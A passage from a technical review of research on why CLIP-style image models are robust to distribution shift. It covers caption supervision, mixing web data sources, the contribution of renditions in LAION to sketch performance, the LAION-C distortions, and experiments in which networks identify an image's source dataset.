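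Later experiments complicate that result, and one exception is in Shi and colleagues' own data. SLIP adds SimCLR's comparison of altered copies of an image to CLIP's loss. SLIP models trained on YFCC had an average effective robustness of 3.2 points, compared with −1.3 for ordinary CLIP models from the same team, even when the baseline included both ImageNet and YFCC accuracy. The gain varied between tests, and Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from it, partly because the altered copies may amount to different training data.

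Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, compared CLIP training with label training on several web datasets, taking the labels from class names in the captions. The label-trained models were always less robust than the CLIP models when both were trained on YFCC, but sometimes more robust when both were trained on LAION or Conceptual 12M. Which method is better therefore depends on the dataset, which we would not expect if the training data alone explained robustness.

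Feuer and colleagues' smaller YFCC experiments allow a rough comparison of the effects of image selection and caption training. CLIP models trained on 2 million random YFCC images averaged 5.4% on the shifted tests. Training on 2.3 million images whose captions named an ImageNet category raised this to 8.7%, while a label-trained model on the same selected images scored 6.5%. Selecting the images added 3.3 points, and using captions instead of labels added 2.2. Part of both gains reflects higher accuracy on ImageNet. These models scored only 12% to 15% on ImageNet, so they are unreliable evidence about large ones. The researchers warn against extrapolating from low-accuracy models when the loss function changes.

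The most direct challenge to Fang and colleagues came from Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*. Their example is a training set in which cows nearly always stand on grass. Cows vary a lot in appearance and grass hardly varies at all, so a classifier trained on labels tends to pick up the grass. In a simplified model with two classes, each picture has one feature for the animal and one for the background. After contrastive training, the similarity between a picture and the prompt for "cow" is approximately

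$$(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{animal}}+(2p-1)\,z_{\text{background}},$$

where σ² is the variance of the animal's appearance within a class and *p* is the share of training pictures in which the background agrees with the label. If σ = 1 and *p* is close to 1, the animal counts about twice as much as the background. The reason is that contrastive training also has to separate one cow's caption from another's, which forces the model to learn how cows differ. On pictures with a misleading background, such as a cow on a beach, the contrastive model is right 69% of the time, and the label-trained model at most a third of the time.

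This advantage requires captions that describe the cow. If the captions contain only the word "cow", the σ² term vanishes, the two features get nearly equal weight, and accuracy on the misleading pictures drops to about 50%.

Xue and colleagues also trained small networks on top of frozen encoders, using two datasets of captioned images, and tested them on six shifted versions of ImageNet. Training on captions gave higher effective robustness than training on labels, and reducing the captions to labels lowered it. But the caption models were less accurate on the standard test, so they were only about as accurate as the label models on the shifted versions. These results modestly support a mechanism that Xue and colleagues proved only for linear encoders.

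The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to, because ImageNet-Captions is a weak test of what rich captions could do. A Flickr title like "A Phone Call at Night" contains almost no information about how the payphone in the picture looks. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found that more descriptive text on ImageNet-Captions improved a different kind of robustness, making predictions depend less on how common each category was in training. In an experiment by Feuer and colleagues on 100 ImageNet categories, blanking every caption word except the class names and prompt words cut standard accuracy from 57.4% to 47.6% and average shifted accuracy from 21.7% to 17.7%. The ratio of shifted to standard accuracy hardly changed (0.38 to 0.37), so the extra words in ordinary web captions seem to help accuracy much more than robustness.

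### Six web sources and their mixtures

Fang and colleagues compared only two collections, ImageNet-Captions and YFCC. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained the same type of CLIP model on each of six web sources and tested the resulting models on four natural distribution shifts.

| Training data | Origin | Image-text pairs (millions) | Shifts on which it stood out |
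|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 | None |
| LAION | Common Crawl | 15.5 | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual 12M | Web pages | 9.6 | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums | 11.9 | ObjectNet |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 | None |
| Shutterstock | Stock image site | 15.5 | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |

On ImageNetV2, models trained on the six sources all fell on the same line. On the other shifts they differed widely, and no source was best on all of them. Wikipedia's careful curation did not give it an advantage.

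Nguyen and colleagues found that combining sources did not give a model all their strengths. When they mixed 7.5 million pairs from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, the models' effective robustness fell between the levels of the two sources. Changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Using all 30 million pairs did not raise it above that of the 15-million-pair mixture. Models trained on an equal mixture of all six sources were less robust on each shift than models trained on the best single source for that shift.

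Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model. There are two classes, +1 and −1, and each example is *x* = *y*θ plus noise, where *y* is the class and θ is the direction that separates the classes in that dataset. A model trained on the data learns an estimate of θ. Its accuracy on a test set *k*, which has its own direction θₖ, is approximately

$$\mathrm{acc}_k=\Phi\big(c\,s_k\cos(\theta_k,\theta)\big).$$

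Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The factor *s*ₖ measures how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in the test, and the cosine measures how well the training direction matches the test direction. Everything about the amount of training data and the training algorithm goes into *c*. If one now plots Φ⁻¹ of accuracy on the shifted test against Φ⁻¹ of accuracy on ImageNet, the models lie on a line with slope

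$$\frac{s_{\text{shift}}\cos(\theta_{\text{shift}},\theta)}{s_{\text{ImageNet}}\cos(\theta_{\text{ImageNet}},\theta)}.$$

The factor *c* cancels, which reproduces the finding that more data or a different algorithm moves a model along its line, while different data puts it on another line. A slope closer to 1 means a more robust model.

Mixing two sources replaces θ with a weighted average of their directions, so the match with each test is also an average. Suppose source A has a match of 0.8 with ImageNet and 0.4 with the shifted test, and source B has 0.6 and 0.54. If the tests are equally noisy, their slopes are 0.5 and 0.9. An equal mixture has matches of 0.7 and 0.47, which gives a slope of 0.67. No mixture of the two has a slope above 0.9.

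The pooled car classifiers of Khosla and colleagues made a similar compromise, which was easy to attribute to the classifiers being linear. A deep network could in principle learn separate cues for sketches and photographs, so the theory does not explain why Nguyen and colleagues' networks also had intermediate robustness when trained on mixed data. Nguyen and colleagues did find that averaging the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model gave the same robustness as training one model on the mixture, which suggests that the network gained little from seeing both sources together.

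Mixing data sources can still be useful. The result concerns robustness at a given ImageNet accuracy, and a larger mixture may be more accurate overall. Adding a strong source to a weak one can also make a model much more robust. When Feuer and colleagues added LAION images to a labelled set drawn from ImageNet and another collection, their label-trained model's average accuracy on the shifted tests rose from 39.5% to 54.6%, while its standard accuracy stayed at 83%.

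Nguyen and colleagues trained most of their models on at most 15 million pairs. They argue that the pattern should hold at larger scales because CLIP models of very different sizes follow the same lines. The differences between sources may still matter less in practice once accuracy is high. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four larger CLIP models that had the same architecture but were trained on different web data. Their failure rates on ImageNet-R were all between 6.3% and 9.5%.

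### What "diversity" stands for

Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to a "more diverse training distribution". Their experiments are better evidence that the training distribution matters than that its diversity does, because they changed the whole dataset and did not measure its diversity. ImageNet-Captions and YFCC both consist of Flickr photographs, but YFCC-15M has about 32 times as many images, covers subjects outside ImageNet's categories, and was not filtered by annotators to keep only clear examples of a category. Any of these differences, or several together, could have changed the robustness, although the subset experiments make size an unlikely cause.

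Diversity is also hard to define. *Position* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as more diverse, and found no agreement on what this meant. Some makers meant variety in weather or clothing, others meant ethnicity or the backgrounds of the annotators, and some treated size as if it were diversity. Formal metrics do not resolve the disagreement. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) lists several, including the Vendi Score, which estimates how many effectively different items a collection contains. Such a score depends on how one measures similarity between two images, so a measure sensitive to drawing style could rank datasets quite differently from one sensitive to camera angle.

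Nguyen and colleagues found that the most diverse source did not do best on every shift and that mixing six sources did not help, which is evidence against diversity being a single quantity that causes robustness. They explicitly advise against building a "diverse" dataset by sampling at random from every available source.

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, varied the diversity of the pretraining data while holding the number of images fixed. They pretrained networks on parts of ImageNet or iNaturalist (wildlife photographs), fine-tuned them to recognise 182 animal species in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, and tested them on cameras in new places. With 60,000 pretraining images, using four times as many categories, with a quarter as many images in each, made no difference to robustness.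 Results were also nearly the same whether each broad category was drawn from 4, 8 or 12 of its subcategories. Even pretraining on ImageNet's objects worked as well as pretraining on its animals.

The number of pretraining images did affect robustness. Networks pretrained on 5,000 images were about as robust as networks without pretraining, while 25,000 images already brought a clear improvement. This need not contradict the earlier finding on size, because there the whole training set shrank. Here the 129,809 wildlife pictures for fine-tuning stayed the same, so cutting the pretraining set also changed the balance between two kinds of data.

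These results count against simple versions of the diversity explanation, such as "more categories" or "more breeds of dog". They are weaker evidence about CLIP, because the variations all stayed within ImageNet or iNaturalist, a much narrower range than the difference between ImageNet and the web, and because fine-tuning removes much of the robustness that zero-shot models have. When Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on the wildlife pictures, the models, including those pretrained on OpenAI's 400 million images, were no more robust than ImageNet-pretrained networks of the same accuracy.

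The six-source results better fit a narrower explanation, that a dataset helps with a shift when it contains pictures like those in the test. Shutterstock is full of vector drawings and icons, and it gave the best results on sketches. In Nguyen and colleagues' model, too, a source is useful because its direction matches the test's, and the formula has no term for variety itself. But Shutterstock differs from the other sources in many ways besides its drawings. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need training sets that differ only in one style of picture.

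## Whether the robustness tests are still new to web-trained models

Shutterstock's drawings probably helped its model recognise sketches, and drawings from all over the web may have done the same for CLIP. That possibility threatens a common argument about CLIP:

1. CLIP recognises objects in sketches and paintings far better than ImageNet models do.
2. Its training data contained no sketches or paintings.
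3. So CLIP can apply what it learned from photographs to styles it has never seen.

Nobody disputes the robustness scores, but the claim that the tests are new to the models is weaker. It was roughly true of models trained on ImageNet, and many researchers applied it to web-trained models without checking the training data.

A training set can overlap with a test in two ways. In sample contamination, it contains the test images themselves or near copies of them. In domain contamination, it contains other images in the test's style. For a model trained on thousands of ink drawings of animals, an ink drawing of a violin is not from a new domain, even if the training set included no drawn violins.

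Sample contamination seems to matter little. OpenAI searched CLIP's training data for copies of images from 35 test sets. In the median set, 2.2% of the images had copies in the training data, and the copies rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. ObjectNet had no overlap because its photographs are newer than the training data. Domain contamination is harder to check. Researchers don't have access to OpenAI's data, so they have trained their own CLIP models on edited versions of LAION.

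### Removing the images closest to the tests

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined training images that resemble the test images, not only copies of them. They measured resemblance by the cosine similarity of two images' CLIP embeddings, which reflects both content and style. Resemblance by this measure clearly helps, since a CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of sketches with a near duplicate in its training data, compared with 35% of those with no close match.

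To find out how much of CLIP's accuracy depends on such matches, they made LAION as unlike each test as ImageNet is:

1. They removed duplicates from a 400-million-image version of LAION, which left about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training set.
2. For each test image *t*, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
3. They deleted every LAION image *x* that was more similar to *t* than that, i.e. every *x* with

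$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}}s(t,z).$$

4. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining images.

They did this separately for each test.

| Test | Images removed (millions) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.4 | 68.7 | 68.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.3 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1 | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
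| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 50.2 | 44.8 |

The largest drop was 5.4 points, on ImageNet-Sketch. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on those sketches, so the new CLIP model was still about 30 points ahead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's performance and that the scale and diversity of its data help it learn more general features.

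The researchers said that they had not removed whole domains. If a test contains a sketch of a dog, their procedure deletes similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats, chairs and churches. They did not try to remove every sketch because it was unclear what counts as one, for example whether to include tattoos or a small drawing on an object in a photograph.

### Sorting the web into photographs and renditions

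A year later, members of the same group attempted that removal. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separates natural pictures from renditions by texture. A picture counts as natural if it preserves fine texture, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its textures are flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. Collages, pictures that are mainly text, and unclear cases such as tattoos on a visible hand count as ambiguous.

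One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by these rules. The team used 13,000 of them to train domain classifiers, programs that predict an image's style, and kept the rest for checking. They chose one classifier for photographs and another for renditions, and made both strict enough that 98% of the validation images each one accepted belonged to its domain. This strictness meant that the photograph classifier found only 41% of the photographs in the validation set, and the rendition classifier found only 35% of the renditions.

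Running the classifiers on the 200 million LAION images produced two new datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million photographs and LAION-Rendition with 16 million renditions. At least 7.9% of LAION therefore consists of renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set, or about 5,000 images. With less strict settings, the estimates rise to 13.9% for LAION and 1.2% for ImageNet.

LAION contains sketches and paintings, and OpenAI's data very probably do too. But this alone doesn't show that CLIP needs those images, because it might have learned to recognise drawings by training only on photographs.

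### Training CLIP on photographs alone

To test this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained the same CLIP model separately on four datasets of 57 million images each: LAION-Natural, a random sample of LAION, and two mixtures in which renditions replaced 13 or 16 million of the photographs. They also used their classifiers to clean the tests, because several contained images from the wrong domain. For example, 49 of the 1,000 ImageNet-Sketch images they labelled by hand were natural. The scores below are averages over five cleaned tests made of photographs and seven made of renditions. Some of these tests come from DomainNet, which has images of 345 kinds of object in six styles.

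| Training data (57 million images) | Photograph tests (%) | Rendition tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random LAION sample | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on the rendition tests fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs was slightly higher than with the random sample. The loss on most rendition tests was similar for training sets of between 4 and 57 million images, so it was probably not caused by too little data. The photograph tests cover largely the same categories as the rendition tests, so the photo-only model had learned what the objects look like and mainly failed to recognise them when drawn.

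The mixtures also come close to providing what Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of web sources lacked, training sets that differ mainly in one style of picture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appear in the photographs and which in the renditions, so some of the improvement could come from renditions that happen to show more of the tested objects. That seems unlikely to explain all of the 23-point gain, especially as the same swap slightly lowered accuracy on photographs.

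Effective robustness followed the same pattern. The photo-only models had as much of it as models trained on ordinary LAION data on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. They had much less on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where they were close to ImageNet models. CLIP's leads of 51 and 35 points on those two tests in 2021 are therefore poor evidence that it can handle new styles, but its 40-point lead on ObjectNet does not depend on renditions.

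This doesn't prove that ObjectNet is new to CLIP, because web photographs may include many chairs lying on their sides. The 2023 study found LAION no closer to ObjectNet than ImageNet is, but its similarity measure may not be very sensitive to an object's pose. Neither study used a classifier to remove photographs with unusual viewpoints and then retrained CLIP on the rest.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues say in their abstract that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains. Their results are a little more positive. The photo-only model scored 17.8% on tests with about 200 to 1,000 categories, where guessing would score 0.5% at most. Models that trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. CLIP transfers some of what it learns from photographs to drawings, but much less than its original scores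 suggested.

### How both studies can be right

The 2023 study found a small loss after removing images similar to the tests, while the 2024 study found a large loss after removing renditions. The results are compatible because the 2023 procedure left most renditions in place. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their strict classifiers on the 2023 dataset that excluded images close to any of the six tests, and found that at least 6.4% of its 187 million images were still renditions. That is more than 11 million images, about three quarters of the renditions the same classifiers found in LAION before the removal.

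The experiments suggest that CLIP can recognise a sketch of a dog without having seen a similar one, if it has seen many sketches of other things. It often fails if it has seen hardly any sketches. Much of the remaining accuracy therefore probably came from the drawings left in the training data. This corrects the 2023 conclusion, which attributed that accuracy to general features learned from large and diverse data.

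### New styles and new combinations

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models to compare two kinds of generalisation. Domain generalisation is recognising objects in a style that was missing from training. Compositional generalisation is recognising a new combination of a familiar object and a familiar style, such as a sketched dog after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats.

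They started with captioned photographs, mostly from ImageNet-Captions, and added pictures from DomainNet. They varied only the training data and always tested the models on 15 kinds of object, including axes, lions, pizzas and traffic lights, drawn in one chosen style. The models had to pick the right name from all 345 DomainNet categories.

| Training data | Clipart (%) | Infographic (%) | Painting (%) | Sketch (%) | Quick doodle (%) |
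|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 19.5 | 0.8 |
| Photographs and the other four styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 30.1 | 4.8 |
| The same, plus the other 330 objects in the tested style | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 28.1 | 1.7 |
| The same, plus the 15 tested objects in the tested style | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 44.3 | 51.5 |

Training on other artistic styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, even though the training data included no DomainNet sketches. But the benefit depended on which styles were added. Clipart and paintings helped with sketches, while infographics and doodles had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. Adding all the other styles made no difference to accuracy on paintings. This fits the earlier evidence that training data help when they resemble the test data, and that variety is not useful in itself.

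Training a model on sketches of 330 objects did not help it recognise sketches of the remaining 15. Its accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than without any sketches in training. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, a cue that works in training and fails afterwards. Every training sketch showed one of the 330 objects, so the model could learn to rule out the other 15 whenever the image was a sketch. To check, they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy rose to 36.9%. A model also trained on sketches of the tested objects reached 44.3%, so the replacement closed more than half of the gap.

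This favourable setup resembles the pruned LAION dataset of 2023, which excluded sketches similar to the test images but kept many others. Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalisation may be the main reason models trained on that dataset stayed accurate, but say other factors need to be ruled out.

Generalisation clearly fails for quick doodles. A model trained on doodles of 330 objects recognised new doodles of those objects 50.7% of the time, but doodles of the other 15 objects only 1.7% of the time. It had learned to classify doodles without connecting them to what it had learned from other pictures. Inside the network, doodles used a more separate set of units than the other styles did. Captions that never mentioned the style brought the final embeddings of doodles closer to those of other images, but accuracy on doodles of the 15 objects stayed near zero.

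These were small models with training sets of about half a million to 10 million images, so the exact scores are weak evidence about large ones. The larger experiments were also affected by the problem they were meant to study. With Conceptual 12M as the base dataset, the supposedly photo-only model already scored 48.3% on sketches, because Conceptual 12M contains many sketches.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

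All of these experiments remove something from the training data. The alternative is to test a finished model on something its training data almost certainly lacked. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *LAION-C*. An older benchmark, ImageNet-C, altered ImageNet photographs with blur, noise and similar effects, but blurred and noisy images are common on the web. Li and colleagues therefore designed six stranger distortions and applied each at five strengths. They also reduced ImageNet's categories to 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and chair, so that people could take the same test.

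The study tested 58 image models and 19 people. Each person looked at an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The best-model column gives the highest score on each distortion, so different models appear in different rows.

| Distortion | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Shifted strips and colours ("glitched") | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
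| Broken vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Overlaid picture patches ("stickers") | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 |

The best model overall, a large network from the EVA family, beat the best person by 12 points. The best people and the best models were about level on the mosaic, glitched and line distortions, so the models' lead comes from the other three. Two chat models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% overall, above the average person but below the best one. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%, compared with about 6% for guessing.

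This result limits how broadly the word "illusion" applies. A large CLIP model trained on LAION and then fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 57.3%. If web-trained models could handle only the kinds of images in their training data, it should have done about as badly as the ResNet-50. What it learned carried over to distortions that were probably not in its training data.

The evidence that LAION-C's distortions are new to web-trained models is indirect. Li and colleagues easily found LAION images resembling those in ImageNet-C, and they showed that their own images are harder and further from LAION on a standard measure of distance between image collections (about 70, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C). LAION-C is therefore less like LAION than ImageNet-C is, but this doesn't prove that LAION contains nothing similar.

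The models may also have succeeded for the wrong reasons. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that some models identify the object from what remains of the background. The test images come from ImageNet, which many of the models had trained on, so those models may have learned which backgrounds tend to go with which objects there. If so, dataset bias would explain part of the superhuman score. The models' mistakes also overlapped only modestly with people's, which suggests that models and people use different cues.

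Web data is not the only possible cause of the high scores either. A medium-sized network trained on a large version of ImageNet scored 47.1%, matching the average person, while a CLIP model of the same size class trained on LAION scored 36.4%. The CLIP model cuts images into coarser patches, which may have lowered its score. All six distortions are also computed changes to photographs. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to such changes is at best a weak guide to robustness on real images, so a model that can recognise objects through a checkerboard pattern may still be bad at recognising doodles.

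So the two findings concern different abilities. CLIP's scores on drawings are little evidence of how it would handle drawings if it had never seen any, and "illusion" fairly describes an inference from one to the other. But the word is too strong for web-trained models in general, because the best of them handle at least some unfamiliar distortions as well as people do.

### Coverage as a practical solution

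One could argue that if CLIP recognises sketches because its training data include sketches, then collecting more kinds of images is a solution, and users have no reason to care whether the model "really" generalises. This argument holds for sketches. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised scores on the rendition tests by 23 points and lowered scores on photographs by less than one point.

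Dataset builders could choose the mixture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that overall accuracy, with the two domains weighted equally, was best with between one rendition for every three photographs and equal numbers of both. That range comes from the paper's text; a figure caption reverses it, to between one and three renditions per photograph. LAION has too few renditions by either range, with roughly one for every four photographs. The best mixture for a given user depends on how many renditions they need to classify.

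Training on the distortions in LAION-C also greatly improved accuracy, even for a model that already handled them fairly well. A CLIP model that had scored 57% reached about 88% after Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on other ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions.

But this requires knowing in advance what images the model will be given. CLIP's developers found that its training data contained almost no images resembling those in MNIST, a classic set of handwritten digits. CLIP classified only 88% of the digits correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier trained on the raw pixels. The developers called it naive to assume that a large enough dataset would cover every kind of image the model is later given.

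The training data also has to cover combinations. A thousand kinds of object in 20 styles make 20,000 combinations, and ten camera angles make that 200,000. A model that generalises compositionally needs examples of only some of them. Without that ability, a model can fail on a new combination even when its data covers both the style and the objects, as happened in the doodle experiment.

A model also does not necessarily learn what its data cover. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP models fine-tuned on some domains and tested on another. Having a similar image in LAION predicted success only weakly. Alignment, the similarity between an image's embedding and that of its correct label before fine-tuning, was a much better predictor. Accuracy ranged from almost zero for poorly aligned images to nearly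 perfect for well-aligned ones.

Part of this is unsurprising, because a model that places an image close to its correct label has nearly classified it already. It is more informative that all the fine-tuning methods Teterwak and colleagues tested did poorly on badly aligned images, and that a recent method did slightly worse than a combination of older ones. On well-aligned images, some methods even beat a model trained on the test domain. Fine-tuning on other domains therefore seems to do little to fix the gaps left by pretraining.

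Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to create such gaps by making a trained CLIP model forget DomainNet. The resulting model scored 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches, compared with 57.2% for a model given the same extra training without the forgetting step. But its accuracy was also lower on DomainNet's photographs (73.3% compared with 80.7%), and it was less than a percentage point lower on ImageNet-Sketch. The procedure seems to have removed knowledge of DomainNet more than knowledge of sketches, so it is a weak substitute for training a model without sketches.

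In their other, more useful experiment, Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, each scored for its distance from ImageNet. The fine-tuned model did worse on more distant datasets (correlation −0.76). The correlation was only −0.10 when the score reflected just how the images look, but −0.61 when it reflected just how unfamiliar the category names were. Covering more styles would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved, because the data also have to cover the things people want the model to name.

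## The 2024 finding that networks can name an image's source dataset

Taken literally, solving dataset bias means making datasets interchangeable. Robustness scores do not test for this, because they measure whether models keep their accuracy on new images. Liu and He tested for it by repeating the "Name That Dataset" game with web collections and modern neural networks.

### The design

Liu and He picked datasets they expected to be hard to tell apart. They wanted large, general collections that researchers had built or used for pretraining, and avoided specialised ones such as sets of flowers or city scenes. Their six were YFCC, CC, DataComp, LAION, ImageNet and WIT (the Wikipedia collection).

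They drew one million random images from each dataset for training and another 10,000 for validation, and ignored any captions. They then trained a network to name the source of each image. Their default network was ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image model with 27 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained it on as many images in total, counting repeats, as a standard ImageNet model, or about 128 passes over the training set for three datasets.

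During validation, the program resized each image so that its shorter side was 256 pixels, then gave the network a 224-by-224-pixel square from the centre. The network therefore could not use the image's original size or shape directly, though resizing can leave traces.

The network also judged every image separately. This is much harder than judging a group of images from the same dataset, because small differences between datasets add up over many images. Suppose 60% of the pictures in one dataset show people, compared with 40% in another. Someone who uses only this clue will name the source of a single picture correctly 60% of the time. Given 101 pictures from the same dataset, they can check whether most of them show people and be right about 98% of the time. High accuracy on single images therefore means that the datasets differ in ways that are visible in most of their pictures.

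### Accuracy across datasets and networks

| Datasets | Guessing (%) | Network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC, CC, ImageNet (highest of all triples) | 33.3 | 92.7 |
| YFCC, CC, DataComp (YCD) | 33.3 | 84.7 |
| CC, DataComp, LAION (lowest of all triples) | 33.3 | 62.8 |
| YCD and WIT | 25.0 | 79.1 |
| YCD, WIT and LAION | 20.0 | 67.4 |
| All six | 16.7 | 69.2 |

Liu and He tested all 20 possible triples of six datasets, and accuracy was above 80% on 16 of them. The other four are the triples that contain both DataComp and LAION, which both draw on Common Crawl and use a CLIP-based filter. A classifier that always recognised the third dataset but had to guess between DataComp and LAION would score 66.7%. Three of the four triples are only slightly above that, at 68.2% to 72.1%. The fourth, whose third dataset is CC, is below 66.7%, so the network must also have confused CC with the other two.

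Datasets made in similar ways from the same source are therefore closer to being interchangeable. This doesn't make them less biased, since DataComp and LAION may lack the same things.

Even ImageNetV2, a deliberate re-creation of ImageNet's validation set, is easy to distinguish from the original. Liu and He trained a network on 8,000 images from each, and it distinguished them with 81.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Very few pairs of independently collected datasets are likely to count as unbiased if the standard is that no network can tell them apart.

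The type of network made little difference. AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the deep learning boom, scored 77.8% on YCD, while three later designs (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer) scored between 82.4% and 83.8%. Size also mattered less than one might expect. A version of ConvNeXt with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%. Larger versions did better, but the gains shrank as the networks grew.

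Later studies have reproduced the main result. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained the same network for about 23% as long and got 82.0% accuracy. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, trained three other networks on only 10,000 images per dataset and got between 84.2% and 86.5%. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which is probably why so few images were enough.

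### Ruling out memorisation

A large network can memorize the source of each training image, but that wouldn't help it with new images. High accuracy on the validation set was therefore evidence that the network had learned something more general. Liu and He looked for further evidence in three steps.

First, they varied the number of training images. A network that learns patterns distinguishing the datasets should improve on new images as the training set grows, while one that relies on memory should not, because more images are harder to memorise.

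Second, they varied data augmentation, which randomly changes each training image every time the network trains on it. Cropping keeps a random part of the image, and RandAugment applies random changes such as rotations and colour shifts. MixUp blends two images, and CutMix pastes a piece of one into another. All of these make individual images harder to memorise.

| Augmentation | 10,000 images per dataset (%) | 100,000 (%) | 1 million (%) |
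|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 71.9 | 76.8 |
| Cropping | 66.1 | 74.5 | 84.2 |
| Cropping, RandAugment | 70.2 | 78.0 | 85.0 |
| Cropping, RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix | 72.4 | 80.1 | 84.7 |

In every row, accuracy on new YCD images rose with the number of training images. Augmentation helped most when there were few images. With a million images per dataset, cropping accounted for nearly all the improvement, and adding MixUp and CutMix lowered accuracy very slightly.

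Third, they trained a network to tell apart three separate random samples from YFCC, as if they were different datasets. Since the samples had no systematic differences, the network could only memorise which image belonged to which sample. With 1,000 images per sample it did this perfectly, with or without augmentation. With 10,000 it succeeded only without augmentation, and with 100,000 training failed either way. On new images it was right about 33% of the time, the same as guessing, even when it had memorised the whole training set.

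More images and stronger augmentation make memorisation harder but naming real datasets easier. The pseudo-datasets also show that the procedure does not produce high scores when the datasets do not differ.

The 7,000-parameter network is another argument against memorisation, because it is far too small to store a list of the sources of three million images. If each parameter takes up 32 bits, the network holds 224,000 bits. Such a list, with three equally common sources, needs about 4.8 million bits.

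The pseudo-dataset test doesn't rule out that the network identifies some sources from related photos. In the real task, a validation photo may come from the same Flickr album as a training photo, so a network that has memorized the album can name the source. Memorizing albums doesn't help in the pseudo-dataset task, because each album's photos are scattered at random over the three samples. But related photos are unlikely to explain much of the result. The network still reached 72.4% on YCD with samples of 10,000, and a sample of that size contains only about one in 10,000 YFCC photos, so it would rarely include two from the same album.

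Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, did keep related images apart when they ran the test on chest X-rays. They took 100,000 images from each of four public datasets, converted them to the same format and size, and kept each patient's images in either the training set or the test set. They also cropped the images to the lungs and covered the top corners, where text and other markings tend to appear. A ResNet-50 still identified the source with about 99% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. X-ray collections come from particular hospitals with their own equipment, so this result is little evidence of how web datasets differ, but it shows that a network can recognise a dataset without having seen the same patients in training.

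Liu and He also suggested that the network learns "semantic" patterns, or patterns in what the pictures show. The memorisation tests cannot establish this, because a compression trace shared by one dataset's images could produce the same results. More training data would help a network learn the trace, which would also appear in new images from that dataset. Saleknia and Sabokrou make this objection about traces of image resolution.

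### Testing the features in both directions

Liu and He ran two further experiments on how naming datasets relates to ordinary image recognition. In both, they used linear probing, which means they froze a trained network and fitted only a linear classifier to its features.

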